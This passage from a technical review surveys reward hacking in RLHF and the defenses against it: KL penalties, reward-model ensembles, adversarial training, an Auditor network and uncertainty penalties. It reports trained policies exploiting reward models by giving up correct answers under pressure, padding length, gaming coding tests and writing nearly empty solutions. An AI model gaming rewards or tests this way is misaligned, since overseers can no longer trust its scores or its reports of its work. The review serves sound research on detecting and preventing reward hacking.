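Attackers can avoid constraints that a policy in training may face. Zhang and colleagues used no KL penalty, and their swapping rule produced text that no ordinary policy would write. Suppose that each token of a 2,048-token string of gibberish has a 1-in-1,000 chance under the starting policy. The logarithm in the KL penalty is then about 14,000, so a reward gain of 26 points exceeds the penalty only if β, the strength of the penalty, is below about 0.002. Repetition would make the string more predictable and so reduce the penalty, but the penalty would still strongly discourage gibberish.

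The KL penalty does much less to prevent a mild habit. If the starting policy already uses some phrase to open 1% of its responses, using it every time adds only log 100, or about 4.6, to the KL divergence. At β = 0.1, the penalty is about 0.46, so an extra reward of half a point would outweigh it. Ordinary training should therefore mostly exploit errors in the reward function through fluent text with odd habits, as it did in the runs of Bukharin and Hollinsworth.

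Some developers also train without the penalty. Yu and colleagues did so against the reward model that gave credit to bluffs, and their result supports the skeptics. Their best policy's average score on 15 outside benchmarks rose from 73.5 to 78.2, so the known weaknesses did not ruin training. However, they used those same benchmarks to choose the best checkpoint, which would hide any later decline.

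A reward model that withstands a deliberate attack can still be exploited in training. The Qwen process reward model resisted the token search of Tiwari and colleagues, but policies trained on its scores learned to earn reward by writing very little, which left few steps that could be wrong. Policies trained on Skywork's scores produced elaborate but flawed reasoning. The policies reached rewards above 0.9 on problems from the AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, while solving fewer than 4% of them. Tiwari and colleagues attribute 43% of the gain in reward to style. The low accuracy alone is weak evidence of hacking, because a policy with 1.5 billion parameters would solve few of these problems in any case. The stronger evidence is that accuracy stayed flat while the reward rose almost to its maximum.

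## Trials of ensembles, adversarial training and other defenses

Researchers have tried versions of all three remedies that Amodei and colleagues proposed in 2016: combining several rewards, training on adversarial inputs, and building a reward function that searches for its own mistakes. They have also tried lowering the scores of responses that look unfamiliar.

### Combining several reward models

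If five reward models make different mistakes, a response that exploits one of them should look ordinary to the other four. Thomas Coste and colleagues tested this idea in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, using a gold model with 7 billion parameters and proxies with 7 million to 1.3 billion. The five members of each ensemble learned from the same comparisons and differed only in their random seed, which set the starting weights of the scoring layer and the order of the data. In some runs, 25% of the labels were wrong on purpose, to imitate disagreement among human labelers. Coste and colleagues combined the scores R₁, …, Rₖ in three ways:

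- Mean: (R₁ + … + Rₖ) / k
- Minimum: min(R₁, …, Rₖ)
- Variance penalty: mean − λ × variance, where λ sets the strength of the penalty

Suppose the five members of an ensemble give a poor response scores of 0, 0, 0, 0 and 10, and each give a decent one 1.5. The poor response ranks higher by mean score, 2 to 1.5. The decent one ranks higher by minimum score, 1.5 to 0, and also when λ times the variance is subtracted from the mean. The poor response's scores have a variance of 16, so with λ = 0.5 its penalized score is −6, while the decent response stays at 1.5. But if all five members gave the poor response a 10, it would score 10 under all three rules and rank higher every time.

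Best-of-n sampling with n up to 12,500 showed no overoptimization when the ensemble's rewards were combined by taking the minimum or penalizing variance, whether labels were clean or noisy. Taking the mean led to overoptimization when labels were noisy. All three methods still beat the average single reward model, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones.

Overoptimization was harder to control with PPO. The two conservative rules reduced it, but eliminated it only when Coste and colleagues added a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01, which did not notably reduce performance. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which significantly lowered the final gold reward.

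### Errors that every member shares

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less favorable conclusion about ensembles. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed. For each task, they fine-tuned every model five times, for a total of 25 reward models at each size. Two tasks, summarizing Reddit posts and assisting a user in dialogue, used human preference data. A third rewarded summaries for consistency with their source.

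On ordinary test data, the 25 models had similar accuracy, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points. Their differences were clearer under optimization. On the two preference tasks, a pair of models with different pretraining gave their highest scores to different responses out of 16 more than half the time. Agreement also fell as reinforcement learning went on. Models with the same pretraining agreed more, including when they were wrong, so an ensemble whose members differ only in fine-tuning seed, like Coste's, is less diverse.

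Varying the pretraining helped. When the largest of these reward models picked the best of several Reddit summaries, the pick beat the starting policy's summary 85.3% of the time with a single model, 87.3% with an ensemble that shared its pretraining and 90% with one that did not. A still larger reward model judged the winners. The choice of combining rule mattered little, and the minimum generally did worse than the others. (The minimum also needs a correction to work at all. Since only differences between scores have meaning, one member could score everything higher than the rest and never supply the minimum. Eisenstein and colleagues added a training term that pulls scores towards zero.)

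In the dialogue data, about 8% of responses were in a list format, both among those labelers preferred and among those they rejected. After training against the ensemble, about 50% of the policy's responses were lists. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the post. Summaries rewarded for consistency became short and left out numbers, which reduced the chance of errors. The ensemble did not prevent these changes because all its members rewarded them.

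The two papers disagree more about whether any hacking remains than about the value of ensembles, and much of the disagreement comes from their methods. Coste used the same gold model to label the training data and grade the results, which can hide mistakes it shares with the reward models. Eisenstein and colleagues saw a related effect. They measured less hacking with a judge trained on the same comparisons as the reward models than with PaLM 2, a general language model that was not trained on those comparisons.

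The kind of label error probably matters too. Random errors favor no particular style, and models trained from different seeds may fit them differently. Human labels can have a consistent bias, such as the slight preference for longer summaries in the Reddit data, which every ensemble member can learn. Eisenstein and colleagues also trained roughly to convergence at each strength of the KL penalty, whereas Coste and colleagues stopped most runs after 3,000 steps. Real training uses human labels and has no gold model, so the less favorable results from Eisenstein and colleagues are the better guide to it.

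### The effective size of an ensemble

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, put the problem of shared errors into a formula. Suppose J reward models have errors with the same variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ. The error of their mean then has a variance of σ²/J_eff, where

J_eff = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

is the number of independent models that would do equally well. With no correlation, five models count as five. With ρ = 0.6, they count as 5/3.4, or about 1.5. Ten models count as 1.6, and no number of them can exceed 1/ρ, which is about 1.7. When Afrin and Shihab measured real reward models, an ensemble of four had an effective size of about 1.5.

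In best-of-n sampling, if the errors are normally distributed, the mean score of the chosen response overstates its quality by at most √(2v log n) on average, where v is the variance of the ensemble's error, as given by the formula. This variance excludes any error common to all responses to a prompt, since that cannot affect the choice. A smaller v allows more samples before the bound reaches a given level. With ρ = 0.6, the bound for five models at about 870 samples equals the bound for one model at 100. With infinitely many models, it would reach that level at about 2,150. An ensemble of correlated models therefore delays the problem, but adding more models soon stops helping.

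Afrin and Shihab proved that, without outside information, a designer cannot find the errors that ensemble members share by looking for responses on which the members disagree. Suppose every member scores responses with lists two points too high. The scores are the same as they would be if lists really made responses two points better and every member were right. The members agree perfectly in both cases, and nothing computed from their scores can distinguish the two.

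The designer needs an outside measure of quality, such as a human check or a program that verifies answers. If that measure is noisy, its noise looks like an error that all the reward models share. Two outside measures with independent errors would solve this, but they are hard to find. Afrin and Shihab compared two held-out reward models from different families and found that their scores correlated at 0.42 on grade-school arithmetic and −0.21 on open-ended prompts.

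Their own test of rules for combining reward models shows a modest benefit. On 120 arithmetic problems with 32 candidate answers each, the best single reward model chose a correct answer 7.5% of the time and the mean of five models 10%. The minimum, the variance penalty and two more elaborate rules scored between 9.2% and 10.8%, statistically indistinguishable from the mean's 10%. The policy that wrote the candidates solved only 3% of problems, so the test had little power to distinguish between the rules.

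### Training on attacks

When an attack finds a response that the reward model overrates, the designer can add it to the training data as a bad example. Bukharin and colleagues did this with attacks on their own reward models. They paired each attack response with an ordinary response to the same prompt, labeled the ordinary one as better, and added about 1,000 such pairs to the human comparisons. They then trained a new reward model from scratch and attacked it again. After two rounds, the attack no longer succeeded.

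Policies trained against the new reward model kept improving on the starting policy for two to three times as many steps as with ordinary training. In the experiment with a gold model, the best gold reward was only slightly higher than with ordinary training, so the main benefit was that the reward declined later and by less. The whole procedure took three times as much compute as ordinary RLHF. Adding many more than 1,000 pairs made the policies worse, perhaps because the attack responses resembled each other and the reward model overfitted to them.

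Bukharin and colleagues used a gold model to check whether disagreement between two reward models indicates a bad response. Disagreement had a correlation of −0.70 with the gold reward on attack responses, where disagreement was high, but only −0.05 on ordinary responses. Disagreement is therefore good for finding extreme failures, but subtracting it from every reward during training, as the variance penalty does, may mostly add noise. Checking for disagreement also misses any bad response that both models score highly.

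A reward model that resists one attack may not resist others. The attacker in each round used the same search and the same criterion for success, so its failure may only mean that the errors it could reach were gone. For example, the process reward model that resisted Tiwari's token search then rewarded nearly empty solutions. The longer training runs are better evidence because their policies did not optimize the attack's objective.

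Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, tested against changes that their search was not designed to produce. A policy trained to prefer bad answers proposed likely next words, and at each step they chose the word that balanced a high reward against fluency. This should produce a readable bad answer with a high score. An opposite search found good answers with low scores. They applied both searches to the 5% of training pairs that were easiest for the reward model, which earlier work had suggested are the most influential, and kept only the variants that the model ranked wrongly.

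Pathmanathan and Huang then retrained the reward model and measured how much accuracy it lost when another language model padded the test responses, repeated harmful phrases, or capitalized or misspelled harmful words. Robustness improved by 35% to 45% on average, with no loss of accuracy on unaltered responses. This shows some transfer from one kind of error to another, but the test used only these four kinds of change. Searching for responses that fool the retrained model would be a harder test. The method also assumes that the bad policy's answers are actually bad, which they checked with GPT-4 and Gemini rather than with people.

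### A detector trained against a hacker

Amodei's third remedy was an adversarial reward function. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) builds something close to one from two networks. The Hacker is a policy that is rewarded for high scores from a frozen reward model and penalized when the Auditor detects its hacking. The Auditor uses the reward model's internal activations to estimate the probability A that a response is genuine.

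The Auditor learns from two sets of examples. Preferred responses from the human comparisons count as genuine. A Hacker response counts as an exploit if it outscores the preferred response but differs from the rejected one in an unusual direction inside the reward model, unlike the direction that separates preferred from rejected. When the game is over, an ordinary policy trains on the reward

R × A^γ

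where R is the reward model's score and γ sets the severity. With γ = 2, a score of 10 becomes 7.9 if A is 0.89 and 0.4 if A is 0.21. Those were the Auditor's average estimates for genuine responses and exploits that the reward model itself scored almost equally. (The formula needs positive scores, because multiplying a negative score by a small number would raise it.)

Beigi and colleagues compared defenses on three known exploits: giving up a correct answer when the user objects, writing at needless length, and gaming the tests in coding tasks. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

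| Training | Sycophancy | Length in tokens | Gamed coding tasks | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 142 | 3.8% | 44.8 |
| PPO, no defense | 67.6% | 341 | 56.9% | 79.2 |
| Mean of an ensemble | 49.8% | 219 | 40.6% | 66.9 |
| Bukharin's adversarial training | 47.6% | 198 | 36.4% | 72.8 |
| Retraining on the Hacker's responses | 43.1% | 184 | 32.3% | 70.4 |
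| Auditor | 36.4% | 157 | 18.4% | 78.6 |

The Auditor did best on all three exploits and kept nearly all the helpfulness. Beigi and colleagues think Bukharin's method did worse because its two reward models share biases from their training data, so they don't disagree about these exploits. The comparison with ensembles is weaker evidence because it used the mean, the least cautious of Coste's rules.

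Even with the Auditor, the policy gamed coding tasks almost five times as often as before reinforcement learning. The Auditor also generalized unevenly. An Auditor trained on either sycophancy or length scored at least 0.75 at detecting the other, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When coding was either the training or the test domain, the scores were only 0.55 to 0.62. The Auditor might therefore give little protection against an exploit that the designer did not know about in advance.

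The Auditor is also frozen while the policy trains. Beigi and colleagues argue that it has already faced a stronger opponent, the Hacker. But the frozen reward models in the Atari experiments successfully guided one agent before a new agent exploited them.

### Pessimism about unfamiliar responses

Ensembles fail when all members extrapolate in the same wrong direction. Another approach is to ask whether the response resembles anything familiar, and to distrust its score if it does not. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on a policy's typical responses. The network predicts badly on responses unlike those, so its squared error can serve as a penalty:

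score = r − λ × (prediction error)²

In best-of-n sampling on arithmetic word problems, accuracy with the reward model alone peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at n = 512. With the penalty added, accuracy peaked at 82.6% and ended at 81.1%. The paper describes the improvement as steady, despite this 1.5-point decline from the peak.

The same penalty, trained only on arithmetic, worked better without the reward model than with it on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of varied reasoning tasks. At n = 512, selecting responses with the reward model alone gave 1.7% accuracy, and combining it with the penalty gave 11.0%. The penalty alone, which selects the most typical response, gave 22.1%. Part of the penalty's benefit may come from formatting. In one published example, the reward model ranked a wrong, badly formatted answer first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th.

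The method should work best against strange text such as gibberish, though Yu, Wu and Block did not test that. It should work less well against a policy that overuses an ordinary feature. Lists are common, for example, so a penalty computed on each response separately would barely affect a policy that writes them half the time. The method can also reject a response that is unfamiliar because it is unusually good.

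All of these penalties need an estimate of how uncertain a reward is, and recent work gives limited grounds for trusting such estimates. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, showed that Coste's three rules are special cases or approximations of one formula:

−β log E[e^(−r/β)]

Here E is the average over the possible values of the reward r, and a smaller β means more caution. The result approaches the mean as β grows and the minimum as β nears zero. If r is normally distributed, the formula equals the mean minus the variance divided by 2β. For the scores 0, 0, 0, 0 and 10 and β = 1, the exact formula gives 0.2, while the mean minus the variance term gives −6, which is lower than any member's score.

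The formula is reliable only if the distribution put into it is accurate. Hahami and colleagues calculate that with five reward models, the variance estimate alone has a typical error of about 71%. If all the models in the ensemble overrate a response equally, the estimated variance is zero and the formula makes no adjustment for uncertainty.

*RewardUQ* (2026) compared four ways of estimating uncertainty: two kinds of lightweight ensemble, a method that randomly switches off parts of the network, and a Bayesian scoring layer. No method was best in every case, and the choice of starting model mattered more than the method. Larger models brought diminishing gains, apparently because they were overconfident. The predicted probabilities were fairly well calibrated on a standard benchmark, but the comparison included no policy training. It therefore doesn't show whether the estimates also work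 on the responses that optimization finds, where a defense needs them.

### Delay, repair and guarantees

Ensembles and KL penalties mostly delay hacking, since a policy that moves far enough can still reach an error that all ensemble members share. Adversarial training can remove a known error from the reward model, and in Bukharin's experiments it also delayed the next failure. The Auditor leaves the error in place but withholds the reward for exploiting it, so it protects only as long as it detects the exploit.

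The available guarantees cover much narrower situations. Yu, Wu and Block proved that their penalty improves on best-of-n sampling in a simplified model where the true reward is linear and the networks meet further conditions. They also describe a method by Huang and colleagues (2025) that limits how far the chosen responses may drift from the policy's usual ones. Its results provably do not get worse with more sampling, but in practice it does not easily outperform best-of-n sampling with a well-chosen n.

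Afrin and Shihab's bound on overstatement holds for any errors with tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, but researchers cannot check this condition from an ensemble's scores alone. Afrin and Shihab therefore derived a second bound that requires only a limited range of scores and two outside measures of quality whose errors are unrelated. When they applied it to arithmetic problems with 80 pairs of responses, the bound was valid but useless because it was as wide as the range of possible scores. A useful bound would have required about 100,000 pairs.

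Both of Afrin and Shihab's bounds apply to a choice among a fixed number of responses. The first also covers a search that adapts to earlier scores, provided the errors stay equally well behaved regardless of the search's earlier results. Reinforcement learning makes this condition harder to meet, and Afrin and Shihab do not extend the guarantee to a policy that keeps changing in response to the reward.
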